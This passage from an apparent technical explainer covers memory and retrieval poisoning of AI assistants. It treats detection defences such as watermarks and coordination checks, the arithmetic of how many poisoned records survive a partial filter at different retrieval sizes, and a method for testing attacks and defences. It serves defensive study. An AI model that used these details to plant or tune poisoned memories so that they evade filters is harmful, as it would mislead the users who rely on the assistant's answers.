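With a threshold of 0.90 and the original six records about Dana's dinner, there is no such gap at k = 2, because the second clean record scores 0.92. The gap runs from 0.88 to 0.90 at k = 3 and from 0.60 to 0.90 at k = 5. A designer who raises k may therefore need a stricter detector, which would reject more true records.

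In Gowda's study, a combination of three other checks caught every poisoned record with no false alarms. It relies partly on a watermark, a hidden mark that the system adds to legitimate records when it stores them. This works only if the operator controls how records enter the store, because poison that the assistant itself saves from a conversation could receive the same mark.

*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for coordination among entries at retrieval time. It checks whether the entries in a batch share writers, arrived in a burst or came from similar contexts, and sends only borderline batches to a model that acts as a judge. Across 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, it raised the median share of attacks detected from 30% to 100% and used 67.8% fewer judge calls. The false alarm rate stayed within a bound of about 8.2%.

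A longer list might help this kind of defence, because two poisoned records from the same writer can only look coordinated if both are retrieved. The defence should work less well when an attacker plants a single record. It may also work poorly in a personal memory store, where nearly all the true records come from the same user.

### How a partial filter changes the effect of k

A filter that misses some poison can still change whether a larger k helps. Suppose it catches each poisoned memory with probability d, independently of the others. If the attacker plants N records, the chance that at least one survives is

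$$1 - d^N$$

If the filter removes each malicious record independently with probability $d = 40\%$, at least one of ten survives more than 99.9% of the time, so the filter would do little against an attack that needs only one. If an attack is split into three pieces and needs all of them, all three survive only $(1-d)^3 = 0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ of the time.

The same filter would leave an average of three of the five top-ranked poisoned records. If one clean record in five supports the true answer, that answer would then need a list of at least 19 records to win a vote, instead of 31. The change is bigger when every clean record has a poisoned twin. Removing 40% of the twins would leave about 19 poisoned and 31 clean records in a list of 50, so a vote that had been tied at every k would now favour the truth, if the clean records contain the answer.

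Filters probably do not catch malicious records independently of one another. An attacker may write many similar records, which would tend to pass or fail together, so the average number that pass could be misleading. A designer needs to measure how many malicious records remain in the retrieved lists.

### How to test a choice of k

A useful test changes k and keeps everything else fixed. The tester builds a clean store and a poisoned one, saves a copy of each, and restores the copy before every run so that memories saved in one run do not affect the next. The values of k should include the current setting, some much smaller values, and the largest the designer might use. If the search has two stages, the tester should vary the sizes of the pool and the final list separately.

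For every query, the tester should log the identity and rank of each retrieved record. These logs give the hit rate, the poisoned count and the number of useful records. For multi-hop questions, the tester should also check whether the retrieved records include all the required ones. The tester should then classify the final answer as correct, the attacker's answer, another wrong answer, or no answer.

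The hit rate should count poisoned documents written for any question, not only the current one. When Sung and colleagues planted poisoned documents for every NFCorpus question and searched with a simple form of embedding, documents aimed at the current question reached the top ten 80.5% of the time. Counting all the poisoned documents raised the figure to 96.6%.

They also recorded whether useful evidence and poison appeared together. The results below are for k = 10, with five planted documents per question and the combined search.

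| What the top ten contained | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Useful evidence and poison | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Useful evidence only | 0% | 0.6% |
| Poison only | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 8.4% |

A vote or a better reader might produce correct answers to some of the questions in the first row of the table, but for those in the third row, the retrieved memories contain no evidence to use. A longer list could include the missing evidence for some of those questions. Sung and colleagues kept k at 10 and did not generate answers, so a full test would repeat these measurements at each value of k and add the final answers.

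With these logs, the tester can often work out why the results change as k grows.

| Change as k grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hit rate and attack success rise together | Longer lists reach poison that shorter ones missed |
| The hit rate is flat, but the poisoned count and attack success rise | Repeated claims add up, or the missing pieces of a split attack arrive |
| The poisoned count is flat, useful records increase and attack success falls | Clean memories dilute the poison |
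| Correct answers fall by similar amounts with and without the attack | The longer list itself confuses the reader |

The tester can check an explanation by repeating the two removal tests from *MemPoison*, one that leaves the list shorter and one that refills the empty places.

Small differences need a paired comparison, question by question. Suppose that raising k makes 60 of 1,540 answers wrong and corrects 40 others. Accuracy falls by 20 answers, or 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin is

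$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{60 + 40 - 20^2/1540}}{1540} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

so the fall is at the edge of what chance could produce. Questions about the same conversation are not independent, which probably makes the true margin wider. Resampling whole conversations would account for this.

A test of a defence should repeat the sweep with the defence on, and include both legitimate updates and an attacker who knows about the defence. Without CRCP, Nie and colleagues' results would have suggested that chunking and reranking stop most attacks.
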